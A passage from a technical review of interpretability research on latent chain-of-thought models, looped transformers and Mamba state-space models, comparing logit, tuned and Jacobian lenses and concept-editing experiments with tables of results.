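| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 39.7 → 40.6 | 73.1 / 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 71.3 → 69.9 | 62.3 / 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.4 → 71.0 | 74.9 / 23.1 |

Swapping the written reasoning greatly reduced the models' accuracy, while swapping the latent steps hardly affected it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues conclude that latent steps are placeholders that do not encode reasoning.

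That conclusion is too broad. The models in that study learned latent reasoning on PrOntoQA, the task on which Dilgren and Wiegreffe found latent steps to be unnecessary, and were then tested on questions that depend largely on recall. A model that can do its training task without latent steps is unlikely to use them later. On arithmetic, replacing the steps with averages, which removes roughly the same information as a swap, lowered accuracy in all four models.

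The most precise tests come from a much smaller model. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI model on a task with known intermediate results:

s₁ = x₁
sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, s₂ is the remainder when 6 × 9 + 1 = 55 is divided by 50, which is 5. The answer, s₃, is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. With three inputs, the logit lens found s₂ at all six latent steps, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71.

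Liang and Pan then gave the model a wrong x₂ and restored the hidden state from the correct run at one position. Restoring it at the marker that opens the latent reasoning fully recovered accuracy. The first latent step recovered about 80% and the second about 70%, but later steps recovered nothing. In another test, they let the answer position attend to only one of these positions at a time. Attending to any one of the first four latent steps was enough for most of the accuracy.

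The two tests disagree about steps three and four, probably because these steps hold a usable copy of s₂ but correcting one copy does not help while the answer position still reads the wrong value from earlier copies. Steps five and six failed both tests. The value of s₂ can be read correctly from them too, but its presence there seems to make no difference to the answer.

When a chain had two intermediate results, both were readable in the hidden states, but with three or more, usually only the last one or two were. With a prime modulus, accuracy fell and the intermediate results became hard to read or disappeared. Multiplying by any number except zero under a prime modulus keeps all the remainders distinct, so the earlier inputs continue to matter. Under modulus 50, by contrast, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible remainders, so the model can often discard much of the earlier information.

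Dilgren and Wiegreffe also cite Cywiński and colleagues' causal test on word problems. In three-step problems, CODI stored the first two results at its third and fifth latent steps, and patching confirmed that it depended on them. For arithmetic, the evidence is therefore more than correlational in at least one realistic model.

### Several paths or a flat distribution

A vocabulary projection often spreads probability over several tokens. The Coconut paper interprets this spread as a search. In ProsQA, an early latent step gives some probability to each of several categories, which could mean that the model follows several chains of statements at once. Written reasoning cannot do this, because it has to choose a word at each step.

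The projection alone cannot show whether this is right. A state might give "wumpus" and "zumpus" a probability of 0.5 each because the model is following both chains, or because it is following neither and is uncertain between them.

A third possibility is that the spread has little to do with the problem. Three tokens with logits of 4, 2 and 0 have probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Halving the logits changes the probabilities to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 but keeps their order. Normalisation fixes the length of the hidden state, so a state that has more of its length in directions unrelated to words will have smaller logits and a flatter distribution.

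This may be happening in CODI. In three of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's four models, the top ten tokens hold at least 90% of the probability on a typical arithmetic problem. In the Llama version of CODI, reaching 90% takes the top 5,000 tokens. The model is surely not following thousands of solutions to a problem with at most eight steps. Its highest-ranked whole numbers also passed the changed-question checks about as often as those of the GPT-2 version, so a flat distribution can still have a clear and correct result at the top.

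On ProsQA, the evidence suggests that models which started as ordinary language models do not use their latent steps to search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the top category in Coconut's early readings is usually its final answer, and that the model gives that answer even without latent steps. It may still search in some way while it reads the question. The paper also describes two studies in which models trained from scratch to reason with latent steps do seem to follow several paths at once. One study used only a two-layer network, and it is unclear whether the finding holds for larger ones.

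Li and colleagues report that a model's output can favour one answer well before its hidden states settle on it. The hidden states could therefore represent competing answers until then, but this would not necessarily mean that the model is reasoning through each one.

A causal test could show whether the model is following two paths at once or is only uncertain which one to take. Suppose an early state gives equal probability to categories A and B, and that A leads to C and B leads to D. If the model is following both paths, the next state should contain both C and D, and removing the direction for A from the early state should weaken C but leave D unchanged. If the model is only uncertain, C and D need not appear, and removing the direction for A should only raise the probability of B.

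## Looped transformers: reading a model that reuses its layers

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times at every position before it predicts the next token, whereas Coconut and CODI get extra computation by adding vectors to the input sequence. Looping gives the model more computation without more weights. It also produces many more hidden states at each position, and researchers can apply a vocabulary projection to all of them.

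### Ouro and Huginn

Most of the research concerns two models. Ouro-2.6B has 48 layers and runs the whole stack four times, so a token passes through 192 layers. Huginn-0125, which has 3.5 billion parameters, repeats only its middle part. Two layers called the prelude process the input once, a core of four layers then runs as many times as the user chooses, and two layers called the coda prepare the output. With 16 repetitions, or recurrences, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layers.

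The models also differ in how often the loop receives the prompt. Ouro receives it once, and each later loop works only on the previous loop's states. Huginn's core starts from a random vector and receives the prelude's output at every recurrence. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) calls Ouro's design a carry loop and Huginn's a re-read loop.

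Ouro's training applies the unembedding matrix at the end of every loop. A small component called the exit gate estimates where the model should stop. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), the paper that introduced Ouro, combines the two in one loss for each token:

loss = Σₜ p(t) ℓₜ − β H(p)

Here ℓₜ is the error of the next-token prediction after loop t, p(t) is the probability that the gate stops there, and H(p) is the entropy of these probabilities, which is highest when they are equal. The constant β sets the weight of the entropy term. Without this term, the gate's probability would shift towards the last loop, and the earlier loops would stop receiving the training signal that lets Ouro learn to produce a usable prediction after each of its four loops.

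Huginn is trained only on the prediction after the coda. But the number of recurrences varies randomly during training, so the coda has to work with states from many depths.

### Two readings of the same state

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for hidden reasoning steps in Huginn. They gave it problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to answer immediately, and read the last position after every layer. One of their methods was the logit lens. The other, which they call the coda lens, first sends the hidden state through Huginn's own coda C:

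score(v) = Norm(C(Norm(h))) · uᵥ

The two methods disagreed sharply. The table shows the top five tokens they returned for two of the four core layers.

| Core layer | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| Fourth | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The pattern held across 100 problems. With the coda lens, nearly all of the top tokens at the fourth core layer were numbers or the beginnings of numbers, and almost none were at the first two. With the logit lens, numbers were common at the first three core layers and almost absent at the fourth.

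Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer is different because its output goes both to the next recurrence and to the coda. The coda lens is therefore the better choice for that layer, since it does exactly what Huginn would do if it stopped at that recurrence. In normal use the coda never receives the first core layer's output, so "clarification" is poor evidence of what that state contains. More recurrences may not remove the difference between the layers. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that each of Huginn's core layers settles on its own fixed state, so the model eventually repeats the same cycle, whereas Ouro's states keep drifting.

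Lu and colleagues tested whether Huginn works through a problem in order. If so, for 2 × 3 + 1, the intermediate result 6 should rise in the ranking before the answer 7. They tracked both numbers in 67 problems that Huginn had answered correctly, using the third core layer for the logit lens and the fourth for the coda lens. Both numbers rose quickly in the first few recurrences, with the answer ahead, but in most problems the intermediate result overtook the answer around the sixth recurrence. The researchers see little evidence of step-by-step reasoning, though they accept that their methods may have failed to detect it.

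Their comparison token was "the", which is a weak control because a model that expects a number should rank every digit above it, including digits unrelated to the problem. Comparing the 6 with an unrelated digit would show whether Huginn had computed the 6 at all. Taking one reading per recurrence could also hide the order of two steps if the four core layers complete both in one recurrence.

Huginn's accuracy is better evidence that it does not reason much in its recurrences. Its accuracy on grade-school word problems rose from 3.1% with 4 recurrences to 4.9% with 32, and did not improve after that. When it wrote out its reasoning, Huginn scored 24.9% under the same strict marking. Some looped models do have readable intermediate steps. *Inside the Loop* (2026) trained small looped models to follow a chain of links from node to node and found the nodes in order at successive depths, usually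 advancing about one link per repetition.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The tuned lens learns its translation between layers from the model's final predictions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which computes the translation from the model's derivatives.

If a researcher changes a hidden state by a small vector δ, the final hidden state changes by approximately Kδ. The matrix K, known as the Jacobian, contains the derivative of every final coordinate with respect to every coordinate of the earlier state. It is different for every prompt and position, so the lens uses an average:

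Jₗ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t), over prompts and over positions t and t′ ≥ t

The average includes the effects on later positions, so the lens can pick up content that influences words further on in the text. Reading a state requires one more multiplication than the logit lens:

score(v) = Norm(Jₗhₗ) · uᵥ

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that this lens becomes the logit lens when Jₗ is the identity matrix, and that the two lenses agree at the last layer.

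Fitting the lens takes three steps.

1. Run ordinary text through the frozen model. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, followed the original recipe with 1,000 passages of 128 tokens from Wikipedia and skipped the first 16 positions of each.
2. Work backwards from the final hidden states to obtain the derivatives at each earlier layer.
3. Average the resulting matrices for each layer.

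The lens also gives every token a direction at every layer. Leaving out normalisation, one can move the matrix from the hidden state to the unembedding vector without changing the score:

(Jₗhₗ) · uᵥ = hₗ · (Jₗᵀuᵥ)

The direction for token v is therefore Jₗᵀuᵥ, which researchers scale to length 1 and call dᵥ.

Suppose a model has two-dimensional hidden states, with unembedding vectors (1, 0) for "Italy" and (0, 1) for a comma. If the hidden state in a middle layer is (1, 3), the logit lens scores "Italy" at 1 and the comma at 3. Suppose also that the later layers, on average, move the second coordinate into the first and a fifth of the first coordinate into the second. Then Jₗh = (3, 0.2), so the Jacobian lens returns "Italy". Its direction for "Italy" at this layer is (0, 1), which is the logit lens's direction for the comma.

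Because these directions are in the layer's own coordinates, researchers can also use them for causal tests. Adding αdᵥ to the hidden state injects a concept, and subtracting (h · dᵥ)dᵥ removes it. A swap replaces one concept with the same amount of another. Barez and colleagues consider the ability to run these tests an advantage over the logit lens and tuned lens, which researchers use mainly for reading. Derivatives also exist between states with different numbers of dimensions, so *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) could apply the method to the memory of state-space models.

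### What the average keeps

An average derivative may resemble none of the matrices that went into it, so it is not obviously useful. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that Jₗ would be the best linear predictor of the average later output if hidden states followed a normal distribution. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that real hidden states are far from normal, with a few values much larger than the rest.

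Ostrow and colleagues instead ask which directions survive the averaging. For any direction x of length 1, they show that

|Jₗx| = size × consistency across positions × consistency across prompts

Size is the average effect of x on the final state, and each consistency is between 0 and 1. Suppose one direction changes an output coordinate by +2 on half of the prompts and by −2 on the other half, while another always changes it by +0.5. The average effect is 0 for the first direction and 0.5 for the second. The lens therefore favours content that affects the output in the same way in many contexts, even if the effect is small.

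A few pairs of positions contribute most of the average. Yan and colleagues kept only the 20% of pairs with the largest derivatives when they fitted a lens to Qwen3-8B. This raised the average number of places per prompt where an expected intermediate concept ranked among the top ten tokens from 18.7 to 22.1. They also found that the linear approximation gets worse further from the output, which would explain why the lens does badly in early layers.

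### Findings on ordinary transformers

Gurnee and colleagues found a band of middle layers in which the lens returns meaningful words and edits along its directions change the model's behaviour. According to *U-Space* (2026), they observed that the lens works best after the first third of the network and before the last layers, which mostly contain the next output token. They also argue that the tuned lens tends to skip the intermediate steps of a problem and return the final answer, which is consistent with its training.

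Wang and Reid repeated the experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers. In one prompt, they asked it to describe a sports match without naming the sport. While the model was writing about a boot hitting a sphere, the Jacobian lens at layer 42 gave "football" a probability of 0.54 and "soccer" 0.23. The logit lens returned mostly punctuation and word fragments with probabilities close to zero.

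The table compares their results with the figures they give for the original study. In the first test, the percentage is how often the new concept appeared among the model's top five tokens. In Qwen, the new concept came first in 49% of trials. In the next two tests, the percentage is how often the model's answer changed to match the new concept.

| Test | Gurnee and colleagues | Wang and Reid, Qwen3.6-27B |
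|---|---|---|
| Swap a concept the model is about to report | 59–88% | 69% |
| Swap the intermediate concept in a two-step question | 54–70% | 52% |
| Swap a country, month, animal or number that the answer depends on | 40% | 42% |
| Report a concept injected from outside | succeeded | failed |
| Words from a memorised list that the lens can find | about 25 | 0.7 |

The swaps replicated well, but the last two results did not. The lens also accounts for only a small part of the hidden state. Wang and Reid rebuilt Qwen's states from up to 50 token directions and recovered 4.3% of the variation on average. On another model, Minerva-7B, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found the lens more useful for reading than for editing.

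Gurnee and colleagues call the contents of this band a workspace, a term from a neuroscience theory in which information becomes reportable when many processes in the brain can use it. Here the term describes a function, in that the model can report the content, use it in different tasks and change its answer when someone edits that content. Wang and Reid explicitly make no claim about consciousness. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses that subject. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on the workspace, but their analysis suggests some caution even about the functional claim, because a method that favours persistent and consistent directions will tend to find content that looks widely available.

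### Why Ouro's early loops seemed to contain only punctuation

To use the lens on a looped model, Wang and Reid treat each run of a layer as a separate virtual layer. Counting loops and layers from zero, layer i in loop k of Ouro becomes virtual layer 48k + i. In Huginn, core layer i in loop k becomes virtual layer 2 + 4k + i, because the prelude comes first. The model can then be treated as an ordinary deep transformer whose layers share weights, so the usual fitting procedure works on it.

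When a layer runs several times, standard software for saving its output keeps only the last run, because each run overwrites the one before. In Huginn, one way of setting the number of recurrences turns off gradient tracking inside the core, so every derivative through the core is exactly zero, and the program reports no error.

Wang and Reid first aimed the lens at the final state, as one would in an ordinary transformer. In Ouro, this lens returned punctuation throughout the first three loops, even though the ordinary logit lens, applied at the end of the third loop, already gave the model's final top token for 92% of positions. The punctuation could therefore mislead a researcher into concluding that these loops contain nothing meaningful.

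They then fitted a separate lens for each loop, aimed at the end of that loop. These lenses returned meaningful words from the second loop onwards. The hidden states had not changed, so the punctuation had come from the earlier lens.

Distance alone does not explain the failure. Wang and Reid tested whether the average derivative could carry "Italy" from one end of a path to the other, using several paths and the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". Lenses decoded "Italy" at both ends of each path, although the word is not in the prompt.

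| Path | Virtual layers apart | Overall match (cosine) | "Italy" arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers to a later target | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, within one loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| Ouro, from loop 2 to loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

The path between Ouro's loops preserved the overall hidden state better than the path through Qwen did, but it did not preserve the concept. Overall similarity is therefore a poor test of whether a lens works.

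Wang and Reid trace the loss to Ouro's training. Each loop has to end in a state that the unembedding matrix can decode, so it converts its results into a form close to output tokens, and the next loop converts them back. If the conversion back depends on the prompt, its derivatives point in different directions across prompts and largely cancel when averaged.

They probably overstate the result when they describe the concept as "destroyed" at the boundary and rebuilt by the next loop from the original context. As Olszowiec and colleagues explain, Ouro receives the prompt only once, and after that the prompt exists only in the hidden states. If loop 3 can find "Italy", the states that leave loop 2 must contain either the concept or enough information to work it out again. The experiment shows only that one average linear map cannot carry the concept across the boundary.

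### The boot riddle, loop by loop

A lens for each loop makes the steps of the boot riddle readable in order. The first loop's lens returned "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". The second loop's lens returned "Italy", which remained readable in the third and fourth loops.

Other prompts took more or fewer loops. When asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, Ouro ranked "Paris" first by the end of loop 1. For 47 + 38, the answer settled only in loop 4, although "eighty" was readable at the end of loop 2. Wang and Reid conclude that harder tasks take more loops.

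These are a few hand-picked prompts, and a larger study found no such effect. Olszowiec and colleagues compared mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty in eight looped models. The number of times the top token changed between loops differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest levels. In Ouro, most answer tokens were already final after the first loop. Both findings can be true, because "Italy" is an intermediate concept and Olszowiec and colleagues tracked the next output token. But the claim about difficulty needs a test on many riddles with different numbers of steps.

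Wang and Reid also cite the exit gate, which assigns probabilities of 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49 to stopping after loops 1, 2, 3 and 4. This only weakly supports their view that Ouro is mostly finished by loop 3, since the last loop gets almost half of the probability. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six loops, the gate exited 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the answer had stopped changing. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) also casts doubt on whether the gate responds to difficulty, because most tokens exit at about the same depth as their neighbours.

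The readings do match the models' answers on a related question, about the currency of the boot-shaped country before 2002. Wang and Reid counted how often each concept appeared among the main directions that make up the hidden states. Ouro answered correctly with the Italian lira. Over its four loops, "Italy" rose from 177 appearances to 390, while "euro" peaked at 259 in loop 2 and then fell to 188. Huginn answered with the euro, and Italy and related words appeared only five times across its 67 virtual layers.

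### Huginn's reach of two recurrences

In Huginn, too, a lens aimed at the end of the network fails on earlier states, but there is no sharp boundary where it stops working. Each lens works only for states in the one or two recurrences before its target. Wang and Reid showed this with the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is". The table lists where each lens ranked "Tokyo" first.

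| Lens aimed at the end of recurrence | "Tokyo" ranked first in recurrences |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2–3 |
| 8 | 7 |
| 12 | 10–11 |
| 16 | 14–15 |

All four lenses read the same run of the model. Together they show that the answer is present from about the second recurrence almost to the end, although any one of them alone would suggest that it appears briefly and then vanishes.

Uneven spacing between targets can also produce a false trend. With four lenses, the number of readable concepts in Huginn seemed to grow over the recurrences. Wang and Reid then added a lens for the end of every remaining recurrence, which put each state close to a target. With these added lenses, the count stayed roughly level through the middle of the network.

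The core does the same thing at every recurrence, so a lens fitted for one recurrence can be reused for others, saving the compute needed to fit new ones. Wang and Reid fitted separate lenses for recurrences 8 and 12 and found that they had a cosine similarity of 0.9991 at matching distances from their targets.

Huginn keeps recomputing "Tokyo" from the prompt rather than remembering it. When Wang and Reid cut off the repeated input after recurrence 7, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one recurrence and then to about 40,000, which is chance level. When they replaced the repeated input with that of a similar prompt, the model gave the answer to the new prompt in all 30 trials, even when they made the change as late as recurrence 12. This is strong causal evidence, and it does not depend on lens directions because the researchers edited only the input to the core.

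None of this overturns Lu and colleagues' doubts about step-by-step reasoning in Huginn. "Tokyo" is the final answer, so finding it early fits their observation that the answer rises in the first few recurrences. If "Japan" appeared before "Tokyo", that would be much better evidence of intermediate steps.

### Edits that later loops undo

Wang and Reid used the lens directions to swap a concept that an answer depended on, such as a country or an animal. They counted an edit as successful if the answer changed to match the new concept. They ran 192 trials per condition.

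| Model | Where the edit applied | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Layers 24–48 | 42 |
| Ouro | Loops 2, 3 and 4 | 38 |
| Ouro | Loop 2 only | 21 |
| Ouro | Loop 3 only | 29 |
| Ouro | Loop 4 only | 25 |
| Huginn | Last three lens windows | 13 |
| Huginn | Last window only | 13 |
| Huginn | Second-to-last window only | 3 |

Each of Huginn's four lenses covers a stretch of recurrences, called a lens window. Huginn's low scores are partly due to its limited ability. It answered 44% of the unedited questions correctly, compared with 66% for Ouro.

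In Ouro, the later loops partly undid an edit in loop 2. In failed trials, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of that loop but dropped to 44 by the end of loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place. An edit in loop 4 failed because the original answer was already in first place when the loop began. Doubling the strength of the edit in all three loops reduced the success rate from 38% to 7%, so editing several loops does not work better simply because it changes the state more.

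The repair also has limits. Removing a single concept from loop 2 left all 42 of Ouro's correct answers intact. Removing the ten token directions that best described each state in that loop left only 6 correct. Removing ten directions for random tokens, even in loops 2 to 4, left 37 correct. So loop 2 contains information that later loops need, which removing only one direction would not have revealed.

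### Rerouting a concept and injecting one

Huginn's results differ sharply depending on whether an intervention replaces a concept the model has already computed or introduces a new one. When Wang and Reid swapped a concept that Huginn had already computed, the replacement appeared among its top five tokens in 124 of 126 trials (98%), compared with 80% for Ouro and 69% for Qwen.

They also injected concepts unrelated to the model's current task and asked the model what it was thinking of. In Huginn, none of the 97 concepts reached the top 100 tokens at any injection strength. In Ouro, the injected concept ranked first 31% of the time. At the greatest strength, the rank of the concept "lightning" improved from 7,524 to 8 in Ouro, but only from 10,533 to 189 in Qwen and from 15,969 to 3,151 in Huginn.

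Wang and Reid suggest that a model can report injected concepts only if training applies the output matrix at every loop, as in Ouro. The original study by Gurnee and colleagues counts against this as a general rule, because they got an ordinary transformer to report injected concepts. Wang and Reid also compare only one model of each kind, and the two models, Ouro and Huginn, differ in size, training data and how they receive the prompt.

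The 98% may also be less impressive than it looks, because Huginn's last lens window is close to the output, and swapping directions there is nearly the same as swapping the word the model was about to produce. Removing the answer token's direction left none of Huginn's correct answers intact, compared with 53% of Qwen's, which suggests the same thing. Reporting an unrelated concept is harder than producing a different word where a word was already due, because the model has to connect the concept with the question and choose it as the answer.

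### When the lens finds nothing

A lens may find nothing because it is aimed at the wrong target, as in Ouro's first three loops, but a model can also fail the task itself. Wang and Reid showed Huginn a passage in some language and asked who wrote it. The lens found the language more often when it was relevant to the question (100%) than when it was incidental (62%), but Huginn named none of the eight authors correctly. Scoring only the answers would not have shown that the model had the relevant information.

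The results of the memory test depend heavily on how the state is read. Wang and Reid asked each model to remember lists of words and counted how many of the words the lens could find. The count was 0.7 for Qwen, 1.8 for Huginn and 2.4 for Ouro. It roughly doubled for all three when they searched for a combination of token directions that reconstructed the state. Since the models were the same, at least the lower counts measure what the method can find rather than how many words the models can remember.

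All three models also failed a test in which Wang and Reid named a category and asked the model to think of a member. The lens ranked the expected word no higher than unrelated ones. Wang and Reid argue that because the lens consists of derivatives of the output, it cannot detect content that is not influencing the next token.

That argument is only partly right. Jₗ is a fixed average from Wikipedia text, so it does not change when a concept is idle in a particular prompt. If a model stored an idle concept along the same direction it uses when about to mention that concept, the lens should still find it. The lens would miss the concept if the model stored it along another direction that rarely affects the output. A linear probe trained on lists of known words could tell these cases apart. If the probe recovered words that the lens had missed, the model must have stored them in a form that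 the lens does not detect.

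## State-space models: reading the memory as well as the residual stream

Looped transformers repeat their layers at a single position, whereas state-space models carry information from one position to the next in a memory of fixed size. An ordinary transformer instead saves vectors for every earlier token for its attention blocks to read, so the amount it stores grows with the text.

Mamba is the best-known family of state-space language models, and RWKV is a separate design that also keeps a fixed-size memory. Both have a residual stream, so the logit lens and similar methods apply to them directly. But a concept could also be stored in the memory, which those methods do not read.

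### How Mamba stores and retrieves information

Each Mamba layer has its own memory, which researchers call the recurrent state. At every token, the layer updates the memory and then reads from it:

sₜ = Aₜsₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ
yₜ = Cₜsₜ + Dₜxₜ

Here xₜ is the layer's input at token t, and sₜ is the memory after that token. Aₜ determines how much of the old memory the layer keeps, Bₜ determines how it writes the new token into memory, and Cₜ determines what it reads out. The term Dₜxₜ passes the input directly to the output. After some further processing, the output yₜ is added to the residual stream.

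Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, explain that each layer uses only the current token's representation to compute what to write to memory, what to read from it and how much of it to keep. A high value of the selection gate nearly erases the memory in favour of the new token, and a low value leaves the memory mostly unchanged.

The residual stream receives only the part of the memory that Cₜ reads out. Suppose the memory is (5, 0.2), where the first number represents a city mentioned earlier. If the current token has Cₜ = (0, 1), the layer reads out 0.2, and the city does not appear in its output. If 95% of the memory survives each step and a token ten positions later has C = (1, 0), the layer then reads out 5 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 3, and the city reappears. Between those two tokens, a lens on the residual stream could easily miss the city.

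*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) describes the same process for many stored items. Leaving out decay, the memory is a sum of items xᵢ, each filed under a key Bᵢ, and reading it gives

Σ xᵢ (Bᵢ · Cₜ)

An item therefore comes back only to the extent that its key matches the current token's read vector.

### Lenses on the residual stream

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose were the first to try these lenses on the new recurrent models, in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024). They trained tuned lenses for three Mamba models (790 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and a 3-billion-parameter RWKV model. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. This is not very surprising, since the lens only requires layers that add updates to a residual stream.

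The logit lens did much worse in Mamba's early layers than in RWKV's, although the two were similar in later layers. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's tied embeddings, meaning that it uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. In the first layers, the hidden state is still close to the input token's embedding, so its inner product with that embedding is usually high and the lens returns the input token instead of a prediction. Tying cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 also has tied embeddings and the logit lens works reasonably well on it.

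They also edited RWKV's memory by taking the average difference between the memory after "Use French." and after "Write in English.", and adding half of it at the last token before the response. RWKV then wrote a story in French about dogs. A single edit was enough because the memory carries the change forward, whereas the corresponding method for the residual stream adds a vector at every token. So the memory clearly affects what the model writes, but this experiment did not translate its contents into words.

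### A Jacobian lens for the memory

Wang and Reid followed their study of looped transformers with *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, which attempts to read the memory in words. The unembedding matrix cannot be applied to the memory directly, but a Jacobian lens can map a change in the memory to the resulting change in the final hidden state. The usual normalisation and unembedding then rank the tokens.

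The memory at token t can affect the output through what the layer reads from it now and through what survives into the memory at the next token. Wang and Reid fitted a full-path lens, which counts both routes, and a readout-only lens, which leaves out the second. They calculate the full effect gₜ by working backwards from the last token:

gₜ = rₜ + gₜ₊₁Aₜ₊₁

Here rₜ is the effect through the current readout. Suppose rₜ is 1 at each of three tokens and half of the memory survives each step. The full-path effects are then 1.75, 1.5 and 1, while the readout-only effects are all 1. The full-path lens therefore gives more weight to content that stays in memory longer.

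Both the state lens, which reads the memory, and the ordinary Jacobian lens produce a vector in the space of the final hidden state. The joint readout adds these two vectors, r_s and r_h:

r = r_h / |r_h| + r_s / |r_s|

Dividing by the lengths prevents the longer vector from dominating. A simpler version adds the two vectors as they are.

### How well the memory can be read

Wang and Reid tested the lenses on 551 prompts from the original Jacobian lens evaluation. The prompts cover six types of task: two-step questions, mappings between languages, arithmetic with several operations, poetry, association and correcting typos. Each prompt has at least one known intermediate concept that is not part of the requested output.

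The score uses the best rank that a concept reaches at any layer. For each k from 1 to 100, the researchers calculate the share of concepts that reach the top k, then average these shares on a logarithmic scale. For a single concept, this comes to roughly

score = 1 − log₁₀(best rank) / 2

A concept scores 1 if its best rank is first, about 0.5 if its best rank is tenth, and 0 if it stays outside the top 100. The score does not measure whether the model answers correctly.

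Because there are 63 layers, a concept has many chances to rank highly by accident. As a control, the researchers shuffled the coordinates of the memory in a fixed way before applying the lens. The table shows the results for the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2. The first two columns give the results from reading the residual stream.

| Task | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | State lens | Joint readout | State lens, shuffled memory |
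|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.379 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Languages | 0.449 | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.647 | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.027 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Typing errors | 0.292 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

The state lens scored higher than both residual readings on every task. In arithmetic, its score of 0.795 corresponds to a typical best rank between 2 and 3, compared with about 12 for the Jacobian lens. On two-step questions, the joint readout scored clearly higher than either of its parts, so the memory and the residual stream must each reveal some concepts better than the other.

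However, the Jacobian lens is a weak baseline for Mamba-2's residual stream, since even the logit lens beats it on three of the six tasks. On arithmetic, a tuned lens gives the best residual reading, at 0.666. The state lens beats the tuned lens by 0.13, compared with 0.34 for the Jacobian lens. On typing errors, the state lens leads every residual lens by about 0.4.

The poetry results are weak throughout. A score of 0.101 corresponds to a typical best rank of around 60, and the shuffled memory reaches 0.049. The joint readout looks even less convincing, because adding a shuffled memory to the residual reading raised the score from 0.029 to 0.092, while adding the real memory raised it only a little further, to 0.114. On two-step questions, adding a shuffled memory instead lowered the score from 0.475 to 0.431.

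Shuffling is also a rather weak control, because it destroys both the information about the prompt and any general tendency of the lens to return numbers for arithmetic or place names for geography. A stricter control would read the memory from a different prompt of the same family, which would preserve that tendency and remove only the link to the right concept.

The advantage holds in most of the other Mamba models. The better of the two state lenses beat the Jacobian lens on five of six tasks in Mamba-1 and in one version of Mamba-3, and on four of six in another version of Mamba-3. Adding the two readings without rescaling beat the Jacobian lens on at least five tasks in every Mamba model. In Mamba-2, both state lenses also beat the Jacobian lens on all six tasks when the researchers used only the middle half of the layers, so the result does not depend on including the route through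 later memory.

### Seattle and May

Wang and Reid followed individual concepts through prompts such as "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", which Mamba-2 correctly completed with "Canada". "Seattle", which is not in the prompt, appeared with both lenses at the end of "Needle". It then stayed in first place in the memory of layer 28 up to the last token. In the residual stream, it fell outside the top 100 at every layer throughout "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token.

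We would expect this if the memory stores a concept that the current token does not need. The researchers call "Seattle" the intermediate concept needed for the answer, but the question is about the state of Washington. The model may just associate the landmark with its city, so tracking "Washington" would better test whether the memory holds a step of the reasoning.

Other concepts do not follow this pattern. When asked for the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald, Mamba-2 correctly answered 5 even though "May" never entered the top 100 in the memory. "May" did become readable in the residual stream near the end of the prompt, so reading only the memory would have missed it.

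A test with word lists provides evidence that does not depend on selected examples. The researchers gave each model lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words appeared among a lens's top five tokens at any layer. Near the end of a list, the state lens found an average of 7.5 words in Mamba-1, 6.7 in Mamba-2 and 5.9 in Mamba-3. The Jacobian lens found 2.1 in the residual stream of Pythia, a transformer of similar size.

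These counts depend on how many layers the researchers read. In Mamba-1, the count rose from 0.3 with a small selection of layers to 7.5 with all 63. Some matches may also be guesses. In one list, the last 20 words were all cities, including London and Tokyo, and a model predicting another city might well produce one that has already appeared. Counting similar words that were not on the list would show how often this happens.

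### Naming a concept and answering a question about it

To test whether these readings matter to the model, Wang and Reid edited both the memory and the residual stream along the lens's directions. Let a be the direction for the old concept and b the direction for the new one, both with length 1. Coordinate exchange swaps the amounts of the two concepts. Sign-guarded steering always pushes away from the old concept and towards the new one:

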